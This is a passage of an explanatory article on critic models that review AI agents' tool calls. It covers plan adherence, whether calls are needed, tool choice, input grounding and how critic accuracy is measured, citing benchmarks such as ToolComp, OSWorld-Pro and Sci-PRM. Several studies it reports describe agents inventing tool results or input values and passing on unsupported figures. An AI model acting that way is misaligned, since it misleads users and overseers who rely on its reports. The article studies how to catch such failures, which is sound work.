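Jia and colleagues tested the critics, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on 59 runs by a research agent from Hugging Face. The agent was answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. People scored the same runs and sorted 281 known errors by type. The results for the two plan critics were:

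| Measure | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as a person | 69.5% | 86.4% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.672 | 0.917 |
| Consistency over five repeats | 0.628 | 0.827 |
| Errors of this type | 15 | 64 |
| Share of those errors found | 66.7% | 89.1% |

The first row treats the two middle scores as one. Consistency is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

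Adherence to the plan is probably easier to judge than the plan's quality, because the critic only has to compare the plan with the actions, and both are in the record. To judge quality, the critic has to work out what a better plan would have looked like. But the share of plan-quality errors that it found is very uncertain, because there were only 15.

The critics also flagged many errors outside their assigned types. The published precision figures imply that the plan-quality critic flagged 27 of the 281 errors, but people had attributed only 10 of those to the plan. The adherence critic flagged 111, of which 57 were adherence errors. The rest were real errors that people had put in other categories. Separate prompts therefore help to separate the types of error, but they don't guarantee that a critic will flag only its own type.

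This agent had much more trouble following its plans than writing them. Of the 129 most serious errors, 52 involved plan adherence and only 3 involved plan quality. A critic that assumed the plan was good would therefore have missed few of these errors. Other agents may differ, because this one's search component wrote a new plan after at most four tool calls, which limited how long a bad plan could stay in use.

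Jia and colleagues also used critics for logical consistency, efficiency, tool selection and tool calling. Together, the six critics found 95% of the errors, compared with 55% for an earlier single critic. The comparison somewhat favours the six critics, because they had six chances to find each error and the figure doesn't count objections to correct steps.

### Changed requests and impossible subgoals

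A good plan can become a bad one during a run. Suppose the teacher writes halfway through that the class will visit the aquarium instead of the museum. If the agent keeps looking up museum prices, it is following its plan but doing useless work.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined critics' mistakes and found that weak critics often preferred a run that completed the original plan to one that met the user's changed request. They don't report how often this happened. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, shows a critic two complete runs of the same task and tests whether it prefers the better one. Of its 1,171 pairs, 484 are about complex planning. The worse run may contain invented tool results or unnecessary calls, or it may stick to an old plan after the user has changed the request.

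None of the 21 models tested reached 70% on the hard pairs that involved planning over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 45.8%, where guessing would score 50%. There were only 73 such pairs, so GPT-5 may not really be worse than guessing, but its score was far below the 83.9% it reached on the easy pairs with a single request. The labels, which came from a panel of language models, may partly explain the low scores. When two people checked 80 of the planning pairs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.71, the lowest of the benchmark's four categories.

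Telling a critic to assume that the plan is optimal would encourage this mistake. That instruction does no harm in ToolComp, where the question never changes. In a conversation, the agent should write a new plan whenever the user changes the request, so that the critic doesn't judge its steps against the old one.

A plan may also call for something that turns out to be impossible. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics can recognize this. The benchmark, released in September 2026, covers agents that operate a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them where necessary.

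The critic judges the agent against these subgoals instead of the agent's own plan. The subgoals specify what the agent should achieve but mostly leave it to choose how, so the critic has less reason to penalize an unusual approach. They can also reveal wasted effort that doesn't show in the end state. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

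For each step, the critic identifies the subgoal that the agent is working on. It then decides whether the subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal. The researchers compared its answers with 67,264 human labels. The best critic overall was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

| Question | Critic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
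| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, so a critic can't do well just by always giving the more common answer. A critic is scored on a later question only if it answered the earlier ones correctly.

The critic nearly matched people at identifying the subgoal and recognizing when it was complete, but it was much worse at judging feasibility. People labelled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the critic. More reasoning made the critic worse at this. With reasoning turned off, the same model labelled the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases and scored 67.5.

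The researchers suspect that the labels for feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option that an agent can't find may not exist, or it may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened. Progress can also be ambiguous, as when the agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug. However, people agreed with each other far more than the critic agreed with them, so subjectivity can't explain the whole gap.

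This weakness matters for any critic that checks agents against a plan, because an impossible step is one of the best reasons to depart from a plan. Agents differ greatly in how soon they stop working on such steps. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. A critic that rates an infeasible subgoal as feasible could fault Opus 5 for stopping too soon and approve of Sonnet 5 for continuing.

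## Was the call needed, and was it the right tool?

An agent can follow its plan and still make an unnecessary call, such as looking up a price it already has. It can also make a necessary call with a tool that can't do the job. ToolComp's critic gives the action a single label that covers both the need for the call and the choice of tool. Checking them separately helps because the need for a call depends on what the agent already has and can do, while the choice of tool depends on what the tools can do.

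### Two rules that favour calling

Nath and colleagues give their critic two rules that largely determine whether a call was necessary, though they don't ask it that question directly. Under the first, the critic must assume that the agent can't do simple arithmetic, convert units or use simple facts without a tool. The second is the ban on outside information, which applies even to a ticker symbol the model has memorized. Together, the rules require a call whenever the agent uses a fact or result that isn't in the request or an earlier observation.

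Suppose the agent in the museum trip example finds the price of 6.50 euros, multiplies it by 28 without a tool and finishes with 182. The critic should reject "finish" and propose the calculator instead. But if the agent uses the calculator to multiply 2 by 5, the critic has no reason to object.

A critic with these rules is therefore better at catching missing calls than unnecessary ones. It can still notice when the history already contains the information, and the agent's instructions, which it also sees, include the line "Use them if required" about the tools. But under the first rule, even trivial calls count as required, and the critic is supposed to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Every ToolComp question needs several tool calls, so the benchmark can't show whether a critic would approve a call on a question that needs none.

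The rules make sense when somebody has to check the work, because a reader can verify a calculator call at a glance but not a number the agent produced without showing how. Looking up a ticker symbol is also a quick precaution, since the wrong symbol could return another company's share prices without an error message.

Under the first rule, the critic also doesn't have to judge whether the agent needs the tool, which it can't judge well from the agent's output alone. For example, whether an agent needs a calculator for 235 × 48 depends on how reliable that agent is at arithmetic.

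The rules are wasteful when the agent could easily have answered correctly without a tool, as with the capital of France. The waste also grows over the run because, as *CARE-PO* (2026) points out, the result of each call stays in the agent's context and the model has to process it again on every later turn.

### How often agents call without need

*CARE-PO* reports a step-by-step review of 221 runs on GAIA by two Qwen3.5 models. The review found that 68.0% of calls were removable, meaning the agent could have skipped them or merged them with others. Some of these calls may have looked sensible when the agent made them.

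Users don't object to every extra call. In *OverAct* (2026), people judged calls beyond the minimum a request needed. They didn't want 71.2% of them, were neutral about 17.0% and welcomed 11.8%. They were more tolerant when the request was vague. A teacher who asks for help with a museum trip may be glad that the agent also checked the opening hours, so a critic shouldn't treat the shortest run as the only acceptable one.

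Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measure need by experiment instead of setting it by rule. They have a model answer each question once without the tool and once with a compulsory call. The usefulness of the call for question $x$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta^{\star}(x) = s^{\mathrm{AT}}(x) - s^{\mathrm{NT}}(x)$$

Here $s^{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the score with the tool and $s^{\mathrm{NT}}$ the score without it, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if $s^{\mathrm{NT}}$ is below an acceptable level. In a third run, the model decides whether to call the tool.

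One of their tests asked models to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. The table shows the scores of four of the seven models, with the share of questions on which they searched in brackets:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
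| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Gemma searched far too often and Mistral never searched. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but its score was no better than without search, so it apparently searched on the wrong questions. Counting calls would not have revealed this. The last column is an upper limit because it takes the better of two scores for each question, so chance differences raise it.

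Needless calls can also make answers worse. Among questions that GPT-OSS-120B already answered well without searching, forcing it to search lowered its score on 32%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in school mathematics. Giving tools to six leading models lowered their average accuracy on easy questions from 93.2% to 86.4%, but raised it on hard ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. These figures probably exaggerate both effects, because the researchers sorted the questions into easy and hard using the same attempts that served as the baseline, so some questions counted as easy or hard partly by luck.

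Scoring only the final answer can encourage needless tool calls, because they don't lower the score if the answer is right. Zeng, You and colleagues saw tool calls rise by 65% during training that rewarded only correct answers. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% for one with 32 billion, without a loss of accuracy.

Simply telling an agent to use fewer tools works badly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,250 tasks, from ones most models can do unaided to ones that are nearly impossible without a tool. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models made 0.46 fewer calls per task but lost 8.4 percentage points of accuracy overall and 11.1 points on the hard tasks.

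The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model needed a tool. They started the model's reply with a sentence based on that prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This reduced tool calls by 0.48 per task and lowered the score by only 1.7 points. A critic that reads only the agent's text lacks access to those activations. If developers tell the critic to be strict about needless calls, it may start rejecting necessary ones too, much as the agents stopped making them.

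A good test of the need check must therefore cover both kinds of mistake. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) combines tasks that require a tool with control tasks that offer the same tools but need none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, differed by 89 percentage points on the control tasks, where the Llama models tended to call a tool every time.

Having a tool available can reduce an agent's accuracy even when the agent doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that, across six models, 98.2% of answers were correct without tools, but only 63.5% were correct when the models had a related tool that they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A critic can catch this failure only if it also reviews the agent's decision to finish.

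### Necessary Tool-Evidence Paths

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, describe a method that penalizes both missing and superfluous calls. They define need by the evidence that a question requires. A Necessary Tool-Evidence Path lists this evidence as a series of steps:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \left((g_j, t_j, e_j)\right)_{j=1}^{N}$$

Each of the $N$ steps has an evidence goal $g_j$, a tool $t_j$ that should supply the evidence, and the information $e_j$ that the agent should extract from the result. For the museum trip, the first step would use web search to find the school-group price, and the evidence would be 6.50 euros. The second would use the calculator to find the total, and the evidence would be 182 euros.

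The method uses these paths to train an agent:

1. The agent attempts each training question. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turns the attempt into a path by removing superfluous calls from successful runs and adding missing steps to failed ones.
2. During training, the agent states what it wants to find out and calls a tool. A judge model decides whether the stated intention and the call match an unfinished goal on the path.
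3. After the tool returns its result, the judge decides whether the agent's next thought contains the required evidence.
4. A formula turns these verdicts into a reward, which joins the rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

With the weights that the researchers chose, the formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M_{\text{goal}} - 0.1\,D_{\text{dup}}\right)$$

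$H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of pieces of evidence that the agent extracted, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals that it pursued at least once. $M_{\text{goal}}$ counts calls that match no goal, and $D_{\text{dup}}$ counts repeated calls for the same goal. Three versions of the museum trip would earn these rewards:

| Run | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the price, then use the calculator | (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 | 1.00 |
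| The same, plus a call to a weather tool | (1.4 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Guess the price correctly, then use the calculator | (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.50 |

All three runs give the right answer. This formula penalizes skipping the search more than adding the weather call, so it also treats a missing call as a worse mistake than an unnecessary one.

Long and colleagues penalize repeated calls inconsistently. In the main text, they treat a second call for evidence the agent already has as a duplicate and subtract 0.1. In the appendix, they apply that penalty only while the goal is unfinished, and they subtract 0.3 for a call for a finished goal because it matches nothing left on the path.

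One trained agent with 8 billion parameters answers questions about images by cropping them, searching for similar images or searching for text. It averaged 70.34% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.31% for the best of the other trained agents. It also made fewer calls than that agent: 1.89 compared with 2.54 on search questions, and 1.08 compared with 1.86 on visual ones.

The main benefit seems to be efficiency. In a separate comparison, an agent trained without the path reward reached 69.63% with 3.11 calls per question, while one trained with it reached 69.69% with 1.55. The first agent had trained on about half as many questions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

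When the reward covered pursuing the right goals but left out the evidence term and the penalty for repeats, accuracy fell to 55.49% and the agent made 5.36 calls per question. In one such run, the agent looked for the Nintendo Switch release date of the game *Stray*. The first search returned the date, but the agent searched eight more times before giving the correct answer.

In a sample of 300 runs per agent, the penalty for repeats reduced redundant calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%. A judge model labeled the redundant calls, and people agreed with 97 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

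Like reference actions, these paths aren't available to a critic reviewing a new request. The critic does have the agent's action plan, which lists goals and tools but not the evidence that each call should produce. Adding the expected evidence to the plan would take little effort and would let the critic check whether the history already contains it before approving another call.

### When several tools would do

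Choosing the wrong tool was the most common remaining fault in the agent that Long and colleagues trained, occurring in 14.5% of its calls. To judge the choice, a critic needs information about what each tool can do, and a tool's name isn't always a good guide.

ToolComp has three tools that can multiply 28 by 6.50: the calculator, Python and Wolfram Alpha. A critic should accept any of them here, even if the calculator is the simplest. The calculator handles only basic arithmetic, so it would be a poor choice for a linear regression on data from every country, and Python would be a good one.

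A tool's description may state limits that rule out what seems the obvious choice. Suppose a user asks how much it rained in London three days ago. ToolComp's current-weather tool doesn't return past data, and its historical-weather data lags by five days. A web search is therefore reasonable, although a critic that judged the tools by their names would probably pick the historical-weather tool.

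A simpler way to check tool choice is to compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), for example, checks whether the sequences match exactly and whether the agent called the required tools in the right order. But there is often more than one good sequence. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can make independent read-only calls in any order, and that some parameters, such as a limit on the number of results, can vary without making a call wrong. If the teacher also needs the bus fare, the agent can look up the fare and the ticket price in either order.

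In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using such comparisons in training. They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards and measured its accuracy on tasks that need up to six calls. Their own reward, TIER, checks that the calls have a valid format, fit the tools' schemas and run without errors, and that the final answer is correct. It uses no reference sequence.

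| Reward | 2 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 1.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match with a reference sequence | 14.74% | 24.44% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER | 97.89% | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| TIER without the check that calls run | 14.74% | 22.22% | 0% | 0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that reference matching failed because it penalized valid alternatives. The last row casts doubt on this explanation, because its reward doesn't use a reference sequence and the model still failed in almost the same way. Penalizing valid alternatives is still a flaw, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the collapse.

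TIER has the opposite weakness. It gives full marks to any run with valid calls and a correct answer, regardless of length, so it doesn't discourage needless calls. Necessary Tool-Evidence Paths do discourage them, but they name only one tool for each goal. This is a minor problem when the tools are as different as cropping an image and searching for text. But ToolComp's tools overlap, so each step would need to list every tool that could supply the evidence.

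A language model can use a reference more flexibly than a program can. The judge in *CIPO* (2026) receives a reference sequence and an instruction to treat it as one possible solution. Developers could also compare several successful runs of the same task. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) classifies a tool as optional if it appears in some successful runs but not all. This helps find alternatives, although a tool that appears in every run may only reflect a habit the agents share.

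### Sensible calls that return nothing

A necessary call to the right tool can still return nothing useful. ToolComp's critic, judging in hindsight, may then reject the choice of tool as well as the query. The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests this could happen often. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 questions, but searching improved its score on only 154 of them. A critic that judged need by results would reject more than half of the searches the model had good reason to make.

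A critic is fairer if it judges the call without hindsight, as Fan and colleagues instruct theirs to do, and then judges how the agent responds to the result. Trying again later makes sense if a website is down, but repeating the same query is unlikely to help if the search worked and returned nothing relevant. Similarly, when Nath and colleagues classify failed runs, they count repeated identical calls as a fault only if the earlier calls didn't produce errors.

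The path reward gives a rough idea of when a retry is worthwhile. An agent that pursues the right goal but finds nothing still earns the 0.3 for the goal. A second attempt costs 0.1 and earns 0.7 if it finds the evidence, so with a probability of success $p$ it pays off on average if

$$0.7p - 0.1 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

The threshold depends on the weights, which the researchers chose for read-only tools. A better-worded search could easily have a one-in-seven chance of success, while repeating a calculation with the same input has almost none. If a payment returns no confirmation, the agent should check whether it went through before retrying, to avoid charging the customer twice.

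## Checking the tool inputs

An agent picks a tool from a short list, but the input can be almost any text, so it can go wrong in many more ways. In the example about Japan's population, the annotator rejected every input but none of the tool choices. ToolComp's single label for the input covers four requirements, and ordinary code can check some of them more reliably than a language model can.

### Four layers of input checking

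| Layer | Requirement | Failing example from the museum trip | Can ordinary code decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The input has the parameters and types that the tool expects. | The agent sends the calculator an empty input. | Yes |
| Grounding | Each value comes from the request or an earlier observation. | The agent multiplies by 6.50 without having looked up the price. | Yes, if the agent copied the value unchanged |
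| Purpose | The input asks for what the current step needs. | The class is going on a Tuesday, but the agent looks up the weekend opening hours. | Only if the task has a fixed procedure |
| Content | The code, query, units and dates are right. | The agent enters 28 + 6.50 in the calculator. | Partly, for example by running the code |

An input can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. For example, the input 28 + 6.50 fits the calculator's schema, uses two grounded numbers and is meant to find the total cost, but the agent should have multiplied. The calculator will return 34.5 without an error message.

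The software that runs the tools can fully check inputs against the schema, so a critic adds little to this check. How much the check catches depends on how strict the schema is. A schema that describes a date only as text will accept "next Tuesday", but one that requires the form 2026-12-08 will reject it before the tool runs. Developers can therefore catch some content errors with this check by writing stricter schemas.

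Schema errors are still common enough to be worth checking for. According to *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), most of the models it tested regularly produced wrong types as well as wrong values. One of them, watt-tool-70B, got 97.5% of calls right with a single Python tool and 96% when choosing among several, but only 65% with Java tools. This model had more trouble writing an input in a less familiar format than choosing the tool.

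A schema can't show whether the agent was right to leave out an optional argument. Suppose a weather tool reports temperatures in Fahrenheit unless the agent asks for Celsius. An agent that doesn't specify the unit has sent a valid input, but it may then report 50 degrees to the teacher, who expects Celsius. *ToolCritic* (2025), which describes a critic for conversational agents, has separate labels for errors in required and optional arguments. The distinction is useful because a program can detect a missing required argument, while the critic has to work out whether a missing optional one matters.

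The purpose check usually needs a language model, because a program can't tell what the agent is trying to find out. The critic can compare the input with the agent's thought, or with the plan if there is no thought.

Code can check part of the content. It can run a script, convert units or confirm that a return date is later than the departure date. But a script can run without errors and still be wrong, as with the growth rate in the Japan example.

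### Tracing values in code

Mohammadi built a grounding check that doesn't use a language model. It is part of a rule engine for a simulated support desk, where the agent handles refund requests. The program reads the run from start to finish and keeps a pool of known values:

1. It puts the customer's email address and the order number from the request into the pool.
2. At each call, it looks for the input values in the pool and flags any that it can't find.
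3. If the call succeeded, it adds every individual value in the observation to the pool. If the call failed, it adds nothing.

If $G_t$ is the pool before step $t$ and $V(o_t)$ is the set of values in the observation, then after a successful call

$$G_{t+1} = G_t \cup V(o_t)$$

Suppose a customer returns an item that cost 120 euros, and the shop keeps a 10% restocking fee. A correct run would look like this:

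| Tool | Input | Source of the input | New values in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_customer | Email address | Request | Customer's details |
| lookup_order | Order number | Request | Item code, price of 120 euros |
| get_policy | Item code | Order | 30-day refund period, 10% fee |
| check_eligibility | Order number | Request | Authorized refund of 108 euros |
| issue_refund | Order number, 108 euros | Request, eligibility check | Confirmation |

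If the agent invents an item code when it looks up the policy, the program flags the code because it isn't in the pool. The rule about failed calls matters here because an error message might repeat the invented code. If the program added that message to the pool, a second attempt with the same code would appear grounded.

The check is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it has several blind spots:

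- **Wrong but grounded values.** If the agent refunds 120 euros instead of 108, the amount is in the pool because it is the price of the order. Mohammadi needs a separate rule to compare the refund with the authorized amount.
- **Values with a different meaning.** The pool, as Mohammadi describes it, is a collection of values without a record of what each one stands for. A refund of 30 euros could therefore pass the grounding check because the refund period is 30 days.
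- **Pointless calls.** The agent can look up the same order again when it should be reading the refund policy. The order number is grounded and the call succeeds, so nothing looks wrong.
- **Free text.** The program doesn't trace the agent's reason for passing a case to a person or its reply to the customer. An invented promise in the reply goes unnoticed.

Mohammadi later tried to catch the pointless calls with a rule that requires the standard order of steps. The rule caught all 50 pointless calls that he had planted in otherwise correct runs. But when a language model handled the requests, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. In most of those 27, the model had handed the case to a person more than once, and in some it had done so without first checking eligibility. A fixed sequence can therefore replace the purpose check only where the developer wants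 every run to follow that sequence.

### Values that the agent has to work out

Checking inputs against a pool of known values can also raise false alarms. If a teacher writes "next Tuesday" and the agent enters 2026-12-08, the date is correct but doesn't appear in the request. The support desk mostly avoids this problem because the eligibility tool returns the exact refund, so the agent doesn't have to calculate it. ToolComp requires the agent to use a tool for arithmetic, which helps in the same way because each result becomes an observation that later inputs can use.

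Language-model critics also often fail to recognize that the date is right. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested models that see the context and one proposed value and decide whether to accept it. The agent may have copied the value, taken it from an earlier result, used a default from the schema, changed its format or inferred it. The models accepted correct values much less often when the text didn't show them directly. This problem occurred in models with 4 billion parameters and in models with 27 billion.

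The researchers also hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value higher than a wrong one. Every judge fell to chance or below. The judges seem to have relied largely on whether a value appeared in the text, which is roughly what the rule engine does.

Giving the judges the full history helped with values from earlier steps, but not with values that appeared nowhere in it. Stating the expected value and the reason for it did help, and judges then accepted values they had previously rejected. An agent could therefore write in its thought that the request arrived on Saturday 5 December, so next Tuesday is the 8th, which would give the critic a short derivation to check. However, a critic that depends so heavily on visible values might also accept a wrong date that came with a confident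 explanation.

### Evidence that inputs are the hard part

*Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that generates tool-use scenarios from tool specifications. The system picked the right tools in 77% of its records, but the inputs were completely right in only 42% and partly right in another 57%.

Of 360 faulty inputs classified by their worst aspect, 223 had inaccurate values, 44 had irrelevant values, and 93 had a problem with format, type, completeness or parameter names. A schema check that caught all 93 would still have missed about three quarters of the faulty inputs. Optional parameters with an unclear meaning were especially difficult.

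A single wrong input can make a run fail. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong value that still fitted the schema. They compared each run with an unchanged run of the same task. The error raised the share of failed runs from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 runs that had succeeded without the error, 286 failed with it.

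In 157 of those 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In nearly all of these, the agent itself had written correct arguments, so the planted error caused the failure. In 135 cases, the final answer also contained values that the correct observation wouldn't have supported. Agents therefore often pass on the result of a bad call without noticing, and a critic that catches the first wrong input can keep the error from affecting the rest of the run.

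Critics also have trouble judging tool inputs. The early evidence comes from Nath and colleagues, who had the models in their plan test, all from 2024 or earlier, choose between rejected steps and their corrected versions. They then sorted the failures by which parts of the step the annotator had changed. The models often failed when only the input had changed and the thought and tool were the same.

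This result is easy to overstate because Nath and colleagues plot the number and share of failures of each type, but not how often a model failed when it encountered that type. A common type of mistake will produce many failures even if models are good at spotting it. They also count ties as failures, though a model may reasonably call a tie when an annotator has only removed the commas from a number.

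Nath and colleagues also looked at where in the run the models failed. They divided each step's number by the length of the run and grouped the results into fifths. Most models struggled between 60% and 80% of the way through. They suggest that this is where the agent has to combine several earlier observations into one input. In the Japan example, the agent needs the population, birth rate and death rate for its code at this step.

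That explanation makes sense, but the position calculation may also have contributed. A run with three steps can't have a step in every fifth of the run, so short runs add to some fifths and not to others. The failures may also cluster there because annotators corrected more steps in that part of the run.

More recent critics still have trouble when tool calls depend on one another. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 workflows of this kind. On the hard ones, every judge, whatever its size, was 77% to 82% accurate without a reference answer. These results cover whole tool calls, not just inputs, but they suggest that a larger model alone won't solve the problem.

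### Training a critic for scientific tools

The content check is particularly demanding for scientific software, because a critic may have to know which units a chemistry library uses or what a protein database expects in a query. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model to review steps that use web search or Python code in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science.

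They created the training labels in two stages:

1. They ran the tool call. If the search returned nothing, or the code crashed or took longer than 300 seconds, they labelled the step incorrect.
2. For each remaining step, they had a model continue from that point to a final answer several times. A language model also checked the tool, its arguments and how the agent used the result. A step counted as correct only if enough of the continuations reached the right answer.

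With $K$ continuations, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}(a_k = a) \ge \gamma$$

where $a_k$ is the answer from continuation $k$, $a$ is the reference answer and $\gamma$ is the threshold. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

These labels therefore depend partly on what happens later. A sensible search that finds nothing counts as incorrect, and so does a good calculation on a problem the model usually fails to finish. A critic that judged each input on its merits would score lower because it would disagree with these labels.

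Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 8,500 runs to write a short review of each step and predict its label. They then trained it on about 27,300 steps from other runs. The model wrote reviews in groups of eight, and the training reinforced those that scored above their group's average. The score depended mainly on whether the review matched the step's label. The finished critic reads the code without running it.

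They compared Sci-PRM with general-purpose models using F1, which combines the share of correct steps that the critic accepts with the share of accepted steps that are correct. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.829 on steps without a tool call and 0.534 on steps with one. Sci-PRM scored 0.562 on steps with a tool call, which closes only about a tenth of the gap between GPT-5-mini's two scores.

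But most of that drop comes from using F1, which is lower when correct steps are rare, even if the critic makes the same proportion of mistakes. Only 27% of the steps with tool calls were labelled correct, compared with 78% of the others. Random guessing gets an F1 of 0.352 on the steps with tool calls and 0.608 on the others.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, so guessing always scores 50%. The published precision and recall figures imply the following results:

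| Critic | F1 without tool call | F1 with tool call | Balanced accuracy without tool call | Balanced accuracy with tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.608 | 0.352 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.769 | 0.496 | 61.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.829 | 0.534 | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.786 | 0.559 | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Sci-PRM | 0.833 | 0.562 | 73.0% | 70.2% |

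By this measure, GPT-5-mini loses less than 5 percentage points on steps with tool calls. Training improved Qwen3-VL-8B considerably, but only to the level of Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. Sci-PRM also had the advantage of learning from labels produced the same way as the test labels.

The differences between subjects are much larger. On steps with tool calls, GPT-5-mini's balanced accuracy was about 91% in physics, 67% in biology and 57% in chemistry. In physics, it did better on steps with tool calls than on steps without them. The physics code mostly uses SymPy, a general algebra library, so a critic can probably follow the calculation by reading the code. The chemistry code relies on RDKit, a specialized library for working with molecules, and much of the biology code queries outside databases. Sci-PRM reached only 59% in chemistry, not much better than guessing.

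Training helped more with telling real scientific papers from invented ones in search results. GPT-5-mini rejected 87% of the invented papers but accepted only 18% of the real ones. Sci-PRM rejected 88% of the invented papers and accepted 54% of the real ones. So when an agent had found a real paper, GPT-5-mini would usually have wrongly corrected it, and Sci-PRM would have done so almost half the time.

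The most helpful way to check code is to run it. On the biology steps with tool calls, Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 51% correctly from reading alone. When it was given the results of running the code, it labelled 86% correctly according to the paper's table, or 81% according to its text. Sci-PRM got 76% without running anything, only slightly above the 75% that a critic would have scored by rejecting every one of these steps. The comparison is biased towards running the code, because Zhao and colleagues automatically labelled a step incorrect if its code crashed.

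Running the code took an average of 283 seconds per step, mostly because of slow outside services, while Sci-PRM took less than one second. That delay is a serious problem if a critic has to review thousands of steps during training, but it matters much less for a single calculation that someone will rely on. Many scripts also finish almost immediately. A critic could run those and review the slow ones by reading them, as long as the code it runs doesn't change anything outside the test environment.

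## How accurately critics label steps

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 80.2% when Nath and colleagues tested it as a critic on ToolComp. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six much newer models, and the best result was 32.3%. This doesn't mean that critics have got worse, because the two tests set different tasks. Researchers use three main formats:

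| Test | The critic's task | Score from a fixed answer or a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Choose the better of two versions of a step | 50% |
| Every step | Label each step of a run | 63% to 90% |
| First error | Name the first faulty step | 3% to 68% |

The ranges in the last column come from datasets discussed below. They depend on how common errors are and where in the run they occur.

A critic can get very different scores on the same run, depending on the measure. Suppose the agent in the museum example finds the right price but multiplies it by 26 instead of 28, so its final total is wrong. The critic accepts the search and the multiplication but rejects the final answer. If the annotators marked both the multiplication and the answer as incorrect, the critic labelled two of the three steps correctly and scores 67%. It scores 0% on finding the first error, because it picked the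 final answer instead of the multiplication. If it had to choose between 26 × 6.50 and 28 × 6.50, it would probably choose correctly and score 100%.

### Choosing the better of two steps

ToolComp's pairwise test uses the benchmark's 1,731 labels, which cover both plans and steps. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Nath and colleagues ask the critic about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The critic scores a full point for choosing the annotator's correction both times and nothing for choosing the rejected version both times. Anything else counts as a tie and gets half a point.

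The 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 67.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came last with 57.6%, and the two versions of GPT-4o scored 71.2% and 72.6%. Because ties earn half a point, these scores aren't the share of pairs that a model got right. If a model's score is $S$, the share $W$ of pairs in which it chose the correction both times must satisfy

$$2S - 1 \le W \le S$$

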